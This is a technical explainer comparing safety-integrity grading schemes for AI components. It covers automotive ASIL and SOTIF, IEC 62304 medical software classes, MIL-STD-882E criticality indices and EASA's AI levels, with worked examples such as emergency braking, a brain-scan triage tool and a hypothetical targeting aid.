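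Adding the ratings works because each step in exposure or controllability changes the probability roughly tenfold, so addition is a crude way of multiplying the probabilities. Addition also means that a one-step change in any rating moves the level by one, unless the result stays within QM.

### Two ratings of emergency braking

Suppose a car has automatic emergency braking. A neural network detects obstacles in the camera image, and the car brakes by itself if it is about to hit one. The driver remains in charge and must watch the road. The system can fail by braking too late or by braking unnecessarily, and the two failures need separate ratings.

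For late braking, the engineers consider a pedestrian who steps out in front of the car in town at 50 km/h. The pedestrian could die, so the severity is S3. A typical driver has to brake hard for a pedestrian a few times a year, which is E2. If trials suggest that 95% of drivers would brake or swerve in time without the system, the controllability is C2. The three numbers add up to 7, which corresponds to ASIL A.

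For needless braking, they consider a motorway at 120 km/h with another car close behind. The network mistakes the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle, and the car brakes as hard as it can. A collision at this speed can kill, so the severity is again S3. If the car spends 5% of its driving time on a motorway with someone close behind, the exposure is E3. The driver behind has very little time to react, and if fewer than 90% of drivers would avoid a crash, the controllability is C3. The total is 9, or ASIL C. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives similar examples, with some kinds of unintended braking at ASIL C and certain kinds of unwanted deceleration at ASIL D.

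Braking for nothing therefore ranks two levels above failing to brake for a pedestrian. Late braking matters only when braking is needed, which is rare, and the driver can usually do it, whereas needless braking can happen at any time and a driver in another car has to respond. The ratings also give developers a reason to make the network brake only when it detects an obstacle with very high confidence. It would then brake for fewer shadows but probably miss more pedestrians.

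One rating can change because of who buys the car, how it is designed or what role the driver has. If the manufacturer sells the car mainly to commuters who spend 15% of their driving time in dense motorway traffic, the exposure rating for needless braking rises to E4 and the level to ASIL D. If it instead limits the braking to short bursts, so that at least 90% of following drivers can cope, controllability improves to C2 and the level falls to ASIL B.

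A perception network can end up with a low level in a car that the driver supervises if a simpler mechanism limits the harm it can cause. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how BMW assured its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, gives the example of a lane-keeping system. A driver could not control a violent turn of the wheel, so the protection against it needs ASIL D. A simple limit on the steering force provides that protection without any camera. The remaining hazard is a gentle drift out of the lane, which nearly all drivers can correct, so the rest of the system is usually QM.

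### What controllability assumes about drivers

ISO 26262 assumes that drivers are fit to drive, have a licence and obey the law. The percentages refer to drivers like these, not specifically to people looking at their phones, who most need emergency braking.

The percentages are also hard to verify. A manufacturer needs a trial of 29 drivers, with no failures, to be 95% confident that at least 90% of drivers cope. For 99%, it needs about 300 drivers. Manufacturers therefore rely partly on judgement for the lower ratings, and different teams sometimes rate the same hazard differently.

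Automation makes the assumption weaker. If the driver in the pedestrian example is allowed to look away, the controllability becomes C3 and late braking rises from ASIL A to ASIL B. Werling and colleagues arrive at the same ratings, S3, E2 and C3, for a car that drives itself in a traffic jam and meets a vehicle stopped partly in its lane. They also calculate how reliable such a car would have to be, using illustrative numbers. The situation arises once every 50 hours, a collision is certain if the car does not react, and one collision in ten is fatal. If the company allows this scenario one death per billion hours, the car may fail to react with a probability of at most

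10⁻⁹ ÷ (0.02 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

or once in two million encounters. That works out at one collision per 100 million hours, which in IEC 61508 is on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4. The car standard gives the same requirement ASIL B, its second-lowest level above QM. An ASIL therefore can't be converted into a SIL by matching positions on the two scales, and following the ASIL B measures does not show that a car meets the numerical target.

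### Harm without a malfunction

Suppose that the emergency braking fails to recognise a pedestrian carrying a large cardboard box. The camera and processor work, and the software runs the network as built, but the training data included too few people with boxes. The pedestrian is in as much danger as if a wire had broken, but ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions. It starts from a safe specification and addresses departures from it. Werling and colleagues give the example of potholes, which enter the analysis only if the specification already requires the car to respond to bad road surfaces.

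Adding requirements to the specification doesn't solve the problem for perception. A manufacturer could require the car to detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre, but Werling and colleagues expect that intensive testing will always find violations. Developers following ISO 26262 are expected to correct each error they find, which does not suit a component that will always make some.

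ISO 21448 (2022) covers this gap. It deals with the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means safety when everything works as designed. Developers look for weaknesses in the design, conditions that trigger them, such as low sun or an unusual object, and foreseeable ways drivers might misuse the system. If a resulting hazard's severity and controllability are both rated above zero, developers must evaluate the remaining risk against an acceptance criterion, however rare the situation is.

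A common criterion is that the system must cause less harm than human drivers. In another illustrative calculation, Werling and colleagues take 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours of manual driving, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and require the automated system to stay below that rate by a chosen safety factor. For a lane-keeping system with an attentive driver, the target can be much looser, for example one failure to keep the lane in 1,000 hours. This rate is a hundred times what SIL 1 allows, but the driver corrects nearly all the failures, and a manufacturer can demonstrate the figure in road tests.

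Abbaspour and colleagues, of the chip maker Qualcomm, argue that companies often skip this analysis for parts rated QM because they assume such parts cannot be dangerous. In their example, a car has a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The car is on an ordinary road that looks like a motorway and runs close to a real one. The perception software wrongly places the car on the motorway and offers the feature, and the driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle.

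The hazard is rated S2, E2 and C2, which add up to 6, so it is QM. It is also assessed under ISO 26262 as not safety-relevant, because the driver is responsible for switching the feature on only where it is safe. But S and C are both above zero, so ISO 21448 requires the developers to evaluate the remaining risk. Abbaspour and colleagues then assume this risk is too high and add a requirement that the car confirm its location with several kinds of sensor.

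Because the excessive risk is an assumption, the example shows that a QM part can create an unacceptable hazard, but not how often this happens. It also doesn't show a gap in the standards taken together, since ISO 21448 already requires the extra step. The criticism applies to companies that treat QM as the end of the safety analysis, and it is fair because a QM rating can depend entirely on the situation being rare or on the driver stepping in. The hands-off case shows how small the difference between QM and an ASIL can be. Abbaspour and colleagues point out that drivers may not know where the feature is safe to use. If that meant fewer than 90% of them would avoid a crash, the controllability would be C3 and the same hazard would be ASIL A.

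ISO 21448 has no levels of its own, so it gives developers a risk to evaluate but no graded list of techniques. A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, adds guidance for AI components. Werling and colleagues consider the division between malfunctions and design weaknesses workable while a driver supervises the car, because simple limits and the driver's attention cover most of the danger. In an eyes-off car, the perception system has to be free of faults and also perform well enough, and ISO 21448 gives only vague guidance on how to turn a target for the whole vehicle into one for a component. Their method therefore starts from the dangerous behaviour, such as needless braking, regardless of its cause, since a programming error, a flipped bit in memory and a misclassified shadow can all produce it.

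## Levels set by remaining harm: IEC 62304 software classes

The international standard IEC 62304, first published in 2006, grades medical software from class A, the lowest, to class C by the harm that remains possible after protections outside the software have acted. The current rules come from an amendment, IEC's *Medical device software* (2015). Under them, a person who checks the output can lower the software from class C to class A, whereas in cars a driver who can usually avert a crash lowers a part's level by only a step or two.

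### The decision tree

The manufacturer starts by looking for hazardous situations, in which a hazard can actually reach people, property or the environment. A pump motor that runs too fast is a hazard, and it creates a hazardous situation once a nurse connects the pump to a patient. The manufacturer then considers the worst case and answers up to three questions:

1. Can the software contribute to a hazardous situation? If not, it is class A.
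2. With the external safeguards in place, is the remaining risk unacceptable? If not, it is class A.
3. Could the remaining harm be death or serious injury? If so, the software is class C. Otherwise it is class B.

A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. Unclassified software counts as class C, according to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy for medical device makers.

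The manufacturer sets the criteria for acceptable risk as part of risk management, which a separate standard, ISO 14971, describes. Manufacturers should set these criteria before they evaluate any risks. The US regulator, the FDA, wants to see the criteria in writing, and its *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) explains what to submit.

External safeguards can be hardware, an independent software system or a health care procedure. The Johner Institute gives the examples of a motor that cannot exceed a certain speed whatever the software commands, and a user who checks values before anyone acts on them. A second program on its own hardware can also lower the class, but a monitoring routine inside the same software system cannot, although it may make the product safer. If the software is classified as B or C, the manufacturer may add an external safeguard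 and classify the software again, so the manufacturer can sometimes choose between more rigorous development and an extra safeguard.

The Johner Institute objects that the definitions of B and C make little sense, because a manufacturer generally can't sell a product with an unacceptable risk. The definitions are easier to understand given that the decision tree ignores all protections inside the software, so the class reflects how much of the risk reduction is left to the software. The program that controls a ventilator is class C, but its internal checks and careful development can still bring the risk of the finished product down to an acceptable level.

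### Assuming that the software fails

When manufacturers choose a class, they have to assume that the software will fail. IEC gives the reason that there is no consensus on how to estimate the probability of a software failure. The assumption fixes only one factor in the chain that leads to an injury:

P(harm) = P(software fails) × P(safeguards fail) × P(harm follows)

The first factor is 1. The manufacturer can use realistic figures for the other two if it has them. When it doesn't, which is often, *Guidance on the application of ISO 14971 to medical device software*, from the British standards body BSI, predicts that most software risks will have to be judged on severity alone.

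The rule treats software failure as certain, but not the harm that could follow. *Medical device software risk management and IEC 62304 terminology*, from the training company Medical Device HQ, gives the example of a clinician who acts on the software's output. Even if the output is wrong every time, the clinician's actions will not necessarily hurt the patient every time. A manufacturer that assumes harm is certain too will put almost any software with a conceivable fatal outcome in class C. In Jama Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, Christian Kaestner, who helps to draft the standard, says that the 2015 changes were meant to stop manufacturers from consistently ending up in class C, but that it is debatable whether they worked.

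Other manufacturers apply the rule outside classification. The Johner Institute blames the sentence "The probability of a software failure shall be assumed to be 1", because readers tend to miss the words that limit it to choosing the class. In *Software Risk Management & probability of occurrence as per IEC 62304*, a post on a forum for quality managers, Manchikanti asks whether the rule also covers the risk analysis of the whole system, where most protections work by making a failure less likely. If it did, better software could never reduce the estimated risk. The Johner Institute says manufacturers may use more realistic probabilities in that analysis.

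The confusion is understandable because IEC's explanatory notes state in general terms that the probability of a software failure "cannot be considered" when estimating the risk of a hazardous situation. The FDA also recommends setting this probability to 1 in some ordinary risk assessments, because unrealistically low estimates can lead manufacturers to choose the wrong protections.

### What each class requires

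The class determines which development tasks the manufacturer must carry out and document. The table summarises the main differences in IEC's list.

| Task | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development plan and software requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Analysis of how the software could cause hazardous situations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Software architecture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Effective separation of parts where safety depends on it | No | No | Yes |
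| Detailed design of each unit and its interfaces | No | No | Yes |
| Verification of each unit | No | Yes | Yes, with extra criteria |
| Integration testing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Testing of the complete software system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maintenance, version control and handling of problems | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A unit is the smallest part into which the manufacturer divides the software. The extra criteria for class C include whether the code gives its variables correct starting values. System testing did not become compulsory for class A until 2015.

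As in aviation, the biggest step is near the bottom of the scale. More than 30 numbered requirements apply to class B but not to class A, while only six apply to class C but not to class B. The Johner Institute sees little point in arguing about B or C, because professional developers would produce a detailed design and test their units anyway. It recommends working to class C throughout and describes the standard as "the lower limit of non-professionalism". The choice between A and the higher classes matters much more, and it often depends on external safeguards.

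### A scan triage tool with and without a radiologist

Suppose a company sells a neural network that checks head scans from a hospital's emergency department for bleeding in the brain. If it finds signs of bleeding, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's list. A radiologist still reads every scan, and the hospital's rules require this within an hour.

The tool can contribute to a hazardous situation, because if it misses a bleed, the patient may have to wait while the radiologist reads less urgent scans. To classify the tool, the company has to assume that it misses the bleed. The remaining protection is the radiologist's reading, which is an external safeguard because it is a health care procedure.

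To keep the calculation simple, assume that an hour's wait does no harm. Suppose also that radiologists overlook 2% of bleeds, and that one in ten patients with an overlooked bleed dies or suffers permanent damage. The risk for each patient with a bleed is then

1 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002

or one in 500. If the company has set its limit for such harm at one in 200, the risk is acceptable and the tool is class A. Its developers don't have to document an architecture or verify individual units.

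Suppose the company offers a second version to save radiologists' time. If the network finds no bleeding, the tool reports the scan as normal and no radiologist looks at it. Nothing outside the software can catch a missed bleed, so the second factor rises from 0.02 to 1 and the risk becomes one in ten. The tool is class C because that risk is far above the limit and the patient could die, even if the company has not changed the network.

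The network's accuracy does not affect either result. Suppose the network misses 5% of bleeds in the company's tests. The company may use this figure in the full risk assessment if it can justify it. The risk of the second version is then 0.05 × 1 × 0.1, or one in 200, which is just within the limit. The company might therefore be able to sell that version, but it would still have to develop the software to class C.

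Class B doesn't apply in this example because a bleed in the brain can kill, so any unacceptable risk that remains is a risk of death or serious injury. With these figures, the tool moves from class A, the lowest, to class C, the highest, when the share of bleeds that radiologists overlook passes 5%. Class B would suit a tool that sorts scans of minor sprains, where the worst result of a mistake is a few more days of pain.

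The company relies so heavily on the radiologist that it needs good evidence of how well the radiologist's reading works. The Johner Institute notes that manufacturers must check the effectiveness of human safeguards as well as technical ones, usually with usability tests. Error rates from radiologists working without the tool would not be enough, because radiologists using it may look less carefully at scans it has not flagged, as people who check automated systems often do. Patients depend on the radiologist to catch anything the tool missed in those scans.

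The company also doesn't control the safeguard. If the night staff start leaving unflagged scans until the morning, the argument for class A fails even though the code hasn't changed. Manufacturers must monitor user feedback for software of every class, and IEC notes that a problem report can show that software is in the wrong class. By then, the tool is already in use without the design work and tests that class C would have required.

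The company could replace the radiologist with a second network on separate hardware. As with the duplicate runway detector, it would have to show that the two networks do not make the same mistakes. Software that implements a protection also takes its class from the risk it controls, so the second network would be class C, and the company would have to do the most demanding work on that network instead of the first.

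### Software of unknown provenance

The company probably didn't write all of the tool's code. The tool may run on a commercial operating system and use free libraries to decode the images and run the network. IEC 62304 calls such parts software of unknown provenance (SOUP). The term covers generally available software that wasn't developed for use in a medical device, as well as older software without adequate development records. The FDA has a similar category, off-the-shelf software, for generally available components whose life cycle the manufacturer cannot fully control.

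At every class, the manufacturer must record the name, maker and version of each SOUP part and plan how it will handle updates. From class B upwards, it must also specify what the part must do, how well it must perform, and what hardware and software it needs. It must also consider how the part's failure could lead to a hazardous situation and evaluate the supplier's published list of known faults. OpenRegulatory's *IEC 62304:2006 Mapping of Requirements to Documents*, a template for manufacturers, lists the evaluation of known faults as a requirement for classes B and C only.

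Suppose the developers of the image library announce that one version drops the last few slices of scans from a certain machine. If the triage tool is class B or C, the company has to find out whether the tool uses that version and whether the missing slices could contain a bleed. If the tool is class A, this requirement doesn't apply, and the company might not learn of the fault until a hospital complains.

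These duties let manufacturers use ordinary software without rewriting it, but the fault check is only as reliable as the supplier's published list. This is a particular weakness with language models, because their suppliers may not be able to list faults this way.

A manufacturer can't avoid the standard by declaring its whole software system to be SOUP. The standard has a separate route for legacy software, meaning medical software already lawfully on sale but without sufficient evidence that its developers followed the current standard. The manufacturer reviews incidents and risks, compares the existing documents with those the class requires, and decides which gaps are worth closing. It must at least have records of system tests. Kaestner says in Jama Software's webinar that some manufacturers have used this route to cheat.

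### The FDA's two documentation levels

The FDA's documentation level for software is either Basic or Enhanced. A device needs Enhanced documentation if a software failure or flaw could create a hazardous situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury. "Probable" excludes only purely hypothetical risks. Other devices need Basic documentation, although the agency generally also recommends Enhanced for class III devices and for products that combine a device with a drug. *Software Safety Classes (IEC 62304) versus Levels of Concern (FDA)*, from the Johner Institute, describes the agency's three earlier levels, Minor, Moderate and Major.

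The main difference from IEC 62304 is that manufacturers assess the risk before applying any protections. A hardware limit or a checking procedure can therefore make the device safer without lowering its documentation level.

In its examples, the FDA still gives some weight to the clinicians who use the software. An app that tracks eye movements to help assess concussion is Basic, partly because it is not a standalone diagnostic. A cervical cancer screening test is Basic even though it is a class III device, because doctors also have other tests and the patient's history to go on. The FDA treats these limits as part of the intended use, not as protections that the manufacturer adds afterwards. The two are hard to tell apart, and a manufacturer could describe a radiologist's reading as either.

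Two other examples suggest that the triage tool would be Enhanced even with a radiologist. Software that warns critical care staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is Enhanced even though the staff are already monitoring the patient. AI software that screens images of the retina for disease is Enhanced because a false result could lead to serious injury. The triage tool could therefore be in the lowest class under IEC 62304 but at the higher of the two US levels.

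With Enhanced documentation, a manufacturer submits a detailed software design, complete maintenance and configuration plans, and the full procedures and results of its unit and integration tests. With Basic, it submits summaries of those tests and keeps the design in its own files, where the agency can ask for it. Even a Basic submission includes software architecture diagrams, which class A does not require. Manufacturers must produce the same documents at either level, and only what they submit differs. The Johner Institute concludes that arguing over the lower IEC classes is absurd for anyone who also sells in the United States.

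### The planned second edition

The IEC is revising the standard after an earlier attempt failed for lack of agreement. *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), from the testing and certification organisation NSF, reports that the draft replaces the three classes with two process rigour levels. Level I roughly corresponds to class A, and Level II to classes B and C. According to the Johner Institute, a German committee is discussing how manufacturers could reintroduce B and C within Level II, so some may keep the old distinction.

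The criteria are not final. Kaestner and Furlong, in *What to expect in the next revision of IEC 62304*, write that software would qualify for Level I if it is very unlikely to contribute to harm or if the harm would be negligible, and that external safeguards would still count in this assessment. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) describes a stricter condition from the project's design specification, under which Level I software must be unable to contribute to a hazardous situation.

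The certain-failure rule would also become less strict. Manufacturers would assume that the software contains defects, but Kaestner and Furlong expect manufacturers to be able to assign a lower probability to actual failures if they can justify it. This could matter a great deal for learned components, which have measured error rates. The company with the triage tool might use the tool's 5% miss rate, which has no effect on its class today, as part of an argument for Level I. The company would have to show that the rate also holds for patients and scanners outside its tests.

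The new edition would cover all health software, including hospital information systems and wellness apps that are not medical devices. The scope in BSI's *Medical device software* explicitly includes machine learning, but excludes data quality and the validation of behaviour that emerges from training. IntuitionLabs reports that the July 2026 working draft has an annex on AI that gives guidance but adds no mandatory requirements. A manufacturer could therefore comply with the new edition without showing that its network recognises bleeds well, and would need other standards for that.

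Reports disagree about when the new edition will appear. Critical Software, an engineering company that sells help with the transition, announced on its page *IEC 62304 Edition 2* that publication was due on 12 August 2026. It later changed the date to late 2026 or early 2027 and stated that the final draft stage had begun in May. But in July 2026 the Johner Institute reported that the drafters had received almost 1,500 comments on the first committee draft and were preparing a second. It expected a final draft in 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029, slightly later than the IEC's own forecast of October 2028.

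The official record supports the later dates. Serbia's standards body reproduces IEC's project entry, *Health software*, which lists the revision at the committee draft stage, with a committee draft for 29 May 2026. A draft for voting and a final draft normally follow. In October 2026 IntuitionLabs still described the text as a draft that manufacturers cannot use to claim conformity, so the three classes remain in force.

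## Levels set by how much the component controls

In the medical scheme, a triage tool can drop from the highest class to the lowest if a radiologist reads every scan. The US military and EASA also consider the people around a component, but they grade its authority, meaning what it can do without a person's approval, separately from the harm it could cause. The military standard, MIL-STD-882E, then combines the two grades into one index, while EASA keeps them separate.

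### Software control categories and the criticality index

Engineers using MIL-STD-882E first rate how severe a mishap could be. A mishap is an unintentional event that causes death, injury, or damage to property or the environment. It is catastrophic if it could kill or totally disable someone or cost at least $10 million. It is critical if it could partially disable someone for life, put three or more people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. A marginal mishap could injure someone badly enough to miss at least one day of work, and a negligible one would do less harm than that. One possible death is enough for the top category, whereas aviation's top class typically involves several deaths.

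The engineers then choose one of five software control categories:

| Category | Name | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomous | Controls hardware that could cause a mishap, with no planned way for anyone or anything to detect an error and intervene |
| 2 | Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays information that an operator must act on immediately to prevent a mishap |
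| 3 | Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions, with several independent safeguards against each hazard |
| 4 | Influential | Supplies information that an operator uses in making decisions, but the operator does not have to act to avoid a mishap |
| 5 | No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies safety information |

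Category 3 requires redundant, independent safeguards for every hazardous condition the engineers have identified, not just a person who presses a confirm button.

A matrix combines the control category with the severity to give a software criticality index, from 1 (the most demanding) to 5:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
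| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the level of rigour. At index 4, developers only have to run tests aimed specifically at safety. At index 3, they must test in more depth and also analyse the software's requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds an analysis of the detailed design, and index 1 adds an analysis of the code. Index 5 requires no safety work once safety engineers have confirmed that the software has no effect on safety.

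The index sets the minimum work needed to find out how much the software adds to the system's risk. The Department of Defense warns that the matrix does not measure the risk itself, although it looks like an ordinary risk matrix. If the developers leave index 1 tasks unfinished, the programme must record the software's contribution as a high risk. The programme manager then either pays for the missing work or asks the responsible authority to accept the risk formally, and a representative of the users must agree. Unfinished work counts as a serious risk at index 2, medium at index 3 and low at index 4. A weapon can therefore enter service without the analysis its index requires if the responsible authority accepts the risk.

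### Revisions since 2012

The five categories and the matrix date from the 2012 edition and are still in force. The only published revision is Change 1, of September 2023, whose main purpose was to add measures against civilian harm. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists the changes, including a new definition of civilian harm and some minor edits, but lists none to the software tables.

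A larger revision has been under discussion since 2021. A working group from across the armed services considered 31 outside standards as possible replacements and found only one worth a full evaluation. The group rejected that standard, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix. It then looked for weaknesses in the existing text and found 62, according to DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024). The next edition, MIL-STD-882F, would follow only if the group recommended it and a Pentagon standards council approved.

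In May 2026 the Air Force (2026) still cited Change 1 in the safety rules for its Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test centre. Organisations can adapt the scheme, and those rules rename the control categories A to E. They also rate as high any software risk that is serious under the main standard, so a more senior commander has to accept it.

### A targeting aid with growing control

Suppose an army fits its armoured vehicles with a camera and a neural network that labels other vehicles as hostile, friendly or civilian. The mishap to prevent is the gun hitting a friendly or civilian vehicle. This could kill people, so the severity is catastrophic in all four versions of the aid described here, which all use the same network.

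In the first version, the labels appear on a map that helps the commander decide where to look. Before firing, the gunner identifies the target through a separate optical sight and confirms it with headquarters. A wrong label can mislead the crew, but they do not have to act on any label to avoid a mishap. The aid is therefore in category 4, which gives it index 3.

Three US Navy engineers, Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, would probably rate the map higher. Their 2021 paper, *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, treats category 3 as the lowest available to software that provides safety-critical information about a catastrophic hazard. The standard's definitions support this, because category 4 covers "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for marginal and negligible mishaps. But the matrix gives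 an index for category 4 with a catastrophic mishap, which would be unnecessary if the combination were impossible. An engineer could therefore defend either index 3 or index 2 for the map.

In the second version, the aid also points the gun at vehicles it has labelled hostile. The gun cannot fire until the gunner has checked the target through the optical sight and pulled the trigger. An electronic lock also blocks the shot if the target's radio transponder replies as friendly. The lock protects friendly vehicles but not civilian cars, which have no such transponder. The army needs another independent safeguard to protect civilian cars, perhaps a second crew member with a separate camera, before it can claim category 3 and index 2.

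In the third version, the aid fires by itself after a ten-second countdown, which the gunner can stop. This puts it in category 2 with an index of 1, so the developers must now analyse the code as well. The fourth version fires at once, with no countdown. It is in category 1, but the index is still 1, so the matrix requires no extra work even though a person can no longer intervene. If the worst outcome had been critical instead of catastrophic, the same change would have moved the index from 2 to the stricter level of 1.

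The runway detector also moved to a higher level without any change to the network, but for a different reason. In aviation, the pilots' ability to notice an error affects the severity class. The military scheme already counts the operator through the control category, so engineers should not count the operator again by reducing the severity on the grounds that the operator will probably catch the mistake.

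The step between index 1 and index 2 matters especially for learned components. Nagy and colleagues think the index 1 tasks are likely impossible to complete for such components, because the methods for analysing code do not work on a trained network. Their example is a fictional pair of robots that carry hazardous packages to one person. An image-recognition network takes over the steering for the last stretch, in a street where other people look much like the recipient, and a delivery to the wrong person is a catastrophic mishap. For such systems, they advise reducing the network's autonomy until it qualifies for category 3.

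This is sensible if the added safeguards work, but it also gives developers a strong reason to put a person between the network and the trigger, whether or not that person can do much. MIL-STD-882E offers some protection, since it discourages relying on procedures and training alone against catastrophic or critical mishaps. The Air Force's rules for the Arnold complex go further. They give the probability of human error in safety-critical work as 0.001 to 0.1, and a hazard analysis that relies on a person as a main safeguard cannot rate the mishap as less likely than level C, which MIL-STD-882E calls "occasional".

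### EASA's AI levels

EASA has developed its scheme in a series of documents, none of them binding so far:

| Document | Date | Status | AI levels covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Published guidance | 1 and 2 in detail, 3 in outline |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | November 2025 | Draft rules | 1 and 2 |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Draft guidance, open for comment until 12 August 2026 | Adds detail on 3 |

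The notice is the first step towards binding requirements and responds to the EU's AI Act. The work builds on Issue 02, according to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets out the plan for the rules. The notice contains general requirements that do not depend on the technology. A second notice, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA (2026) describes Proposed Issue 03 as the last concept paper in its current plan.

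In Issue 02, EASA starts from a model of automation that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000. The model divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. An AI system's level depends on which stages it supports or takes over, and on how much authority the person keeps. The levels in Issue 02 begin at 1A, but a paper that EASA (2026) presented to aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific includes a level 0.

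| Level | What the AI does | Question that separates it from the level below | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information in the background | | Sorting sensor data that no user sees and no decision depends on |
| 1A | Improves the information a person receives | Does a person deal with it directly? | Predicting another aircraft's path |
| 1B | Helps a person choose what to do | Does it support a decision? | Suggesting a radio frequency that the pilot accepts or changes |
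| 2A | Acts automatically while a person can check every decision and stop every action | Does it carry out the decision? | Continuing a landing unless the pilot breaks it off |
| 2B | Makes some decisions itself and shares out tasks with a person, who can still stop any action | Does it take over some authority? | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts by itself, and a person steps in after an alert | Can the person intervene only when safety or security requires it? | A fleet of drones with one supervisor, who can end a flight |
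| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody involved | Is there no person to step in? | A drone that flies without any supervisor |

The person has full authority up to level 2A, partial authority at 2B and limited authority at 3A.

The boundary between Levels 1B and 2A is less clear than it looks in the table. Issue 02 first says that at Level 1 the person carries out every action, but later allows a Level 1 system to act automatically in some operations without changing its level. Yet it gives Level 2A to an assistant that sets up the aircraft for landing after the pilot has decided to land. The manufacturer of such an assistant could argue for either level, although EASA's rule for doubtful cases is to assume the higher one.

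A system has a single AI level, based on the most it can do. If an assistant normally gives advice but can take control in an emergency, the emergency function sets its level, even if that function is never used. EASA also warns manufacturers against splitting a system into small functions and grading each one. For example, nobody supervises the step in which a network detects edges in an image, so that step could look like level 3B on its own.

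### AI level and assurance level as two dials

The AI level supplements the assurance level. A manufacturer still carries out the usual safety assessment, which gives a DAL for aircraft equipment or a similar level for air traffic control software. Every application needs a full analysis of safety, security and ethics. Both levels affect which objectives apply in the rest of the guidance, which covers how developers build the system, how people work with it and what risk is left over.

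The AI level and the DAL can change independently. The runway outline on the cockpit display is at level 1A because it only adds to what the pilots see. If an airline wants to use it for night landings without radio guidance, the DAL rises from D to C, but the AI level stays at 1A. If the detector steers the autopilot, the AI level rises to at least 2A and the DAL rises to A, which is higher than EASA currently allows for machine learning. A system that adjusts the cabin lighting with nobody watching would have a very high AI level but probably the lowest DAL.

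A single index hides these differences. Under MIL-STD-882E, software that only influences a decision has index 3 if the worst case is catastrophic, and so does fully autonomous software that can cause at most a marginal injury. Both need the same minimum tasks, although the first requires a close look at how operators use the information and the second at what the software does by itself. With separate levels, a regulator can distinguish the two cases.

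EASA's DAL and AI level are not completely independent, however. The pilots' chance of recovering from an error affects the severity of the failure and so the DAL, and their ability to intervene helps determine the AI level. A manufacturer that overestimates how well pilots can intervene and recover could set both too low.

Proposed Issue 03 would add another way to adjust assurance levels, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary on a personal blog. If an AI system demonstrably made flying safer overall, which the summary calls a "net safety benefit", an EASA board could agree to lower its assurance level by one step, but not where a failure could be catastrophic. At Level 3, where people step back from supervising the AI, the draft would have either a remote person intervene after an alert or an independent oversight system take over monitoring. The independent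 system would need to detect the AI's mistakes well, so some of the safety evidence would have to cover that system instead of the AI.

### Advice that nobody can check in time

Both schemes usually assign a lower criticality level to a component that gives advice than to one that acts, because a person can reject bad advice. The person can do this only if there is enough time to recognise that the advice is bad.

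A learned system might tell an airliner's pilots to climb because another aircraft is 20 seconds away in cloud. The pilots cannot see the other aircraft, and calling the controller would take most of the 20 seconds, so they can obey or ignore the advice but cannot check it. If the correct instruction was to descend, obeying could cause the collision the system was meant to prevent.

The system is at level 1B because the pilots make the decision and fly the aircraft. EASA's levels do not depend on how much time the pilots have. The assurance level should reflect the danger instead. Engineers assessing the hazards should find that wrong advice could be catastrophic and that the pilots cannot be relied on to catch it, which would give the function FDAL A. EASA's scheme can therefore deal with urgent advice, but only if the engineers do not assume that an advisory function is harmless.

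Part of category 2 in MIL-STD-882E covers displays, including some that give urgent advice. Suppose the targeting aid's only job is to warn the gunner to hold fire when friendly soldiers move in front of the gun. It controls nothing, but if the warning is late or missing, the gunner may shoot them. The aid is therefore in category 2 and has index 1, the same index as the version that fires by itself.

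The standard is less clear about an operator who has too little time to respond. Its note on such displays literally assumes that the operator never has more time than the response takes, though the drafters presumably meant at least enough time. If the operator has less, no category fits well, because category 1 covers only software that controls hardware. The choice of category makes no difference to the warning aid, since a catastrophic mishap gives index 1 in both categories. For a critical mishap, the choice determines whether the developers have to analyse the code.

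A safeguard can also fail because people have too little time to use it. Suppose the second version of the targeting aid labels one harmless vehicle in 100 as hostile, and the gunner is the only protection for civilian cars. Using the Air Force's range for human error, the gunner would miss between one in 1,000 and one in ten of those mistakes, so the gun would fire on between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 of the harmless vehicles the aid assesses. If the gunner needs eight seconds to identify a vehicle but has only five, the check may catch almost nothing, and the gun would fire on close to one in 100. The aid would formally have no more authority than before, because the gunner still pulls the trigger. Even when people have enough time, they check less carefully than designers expect.

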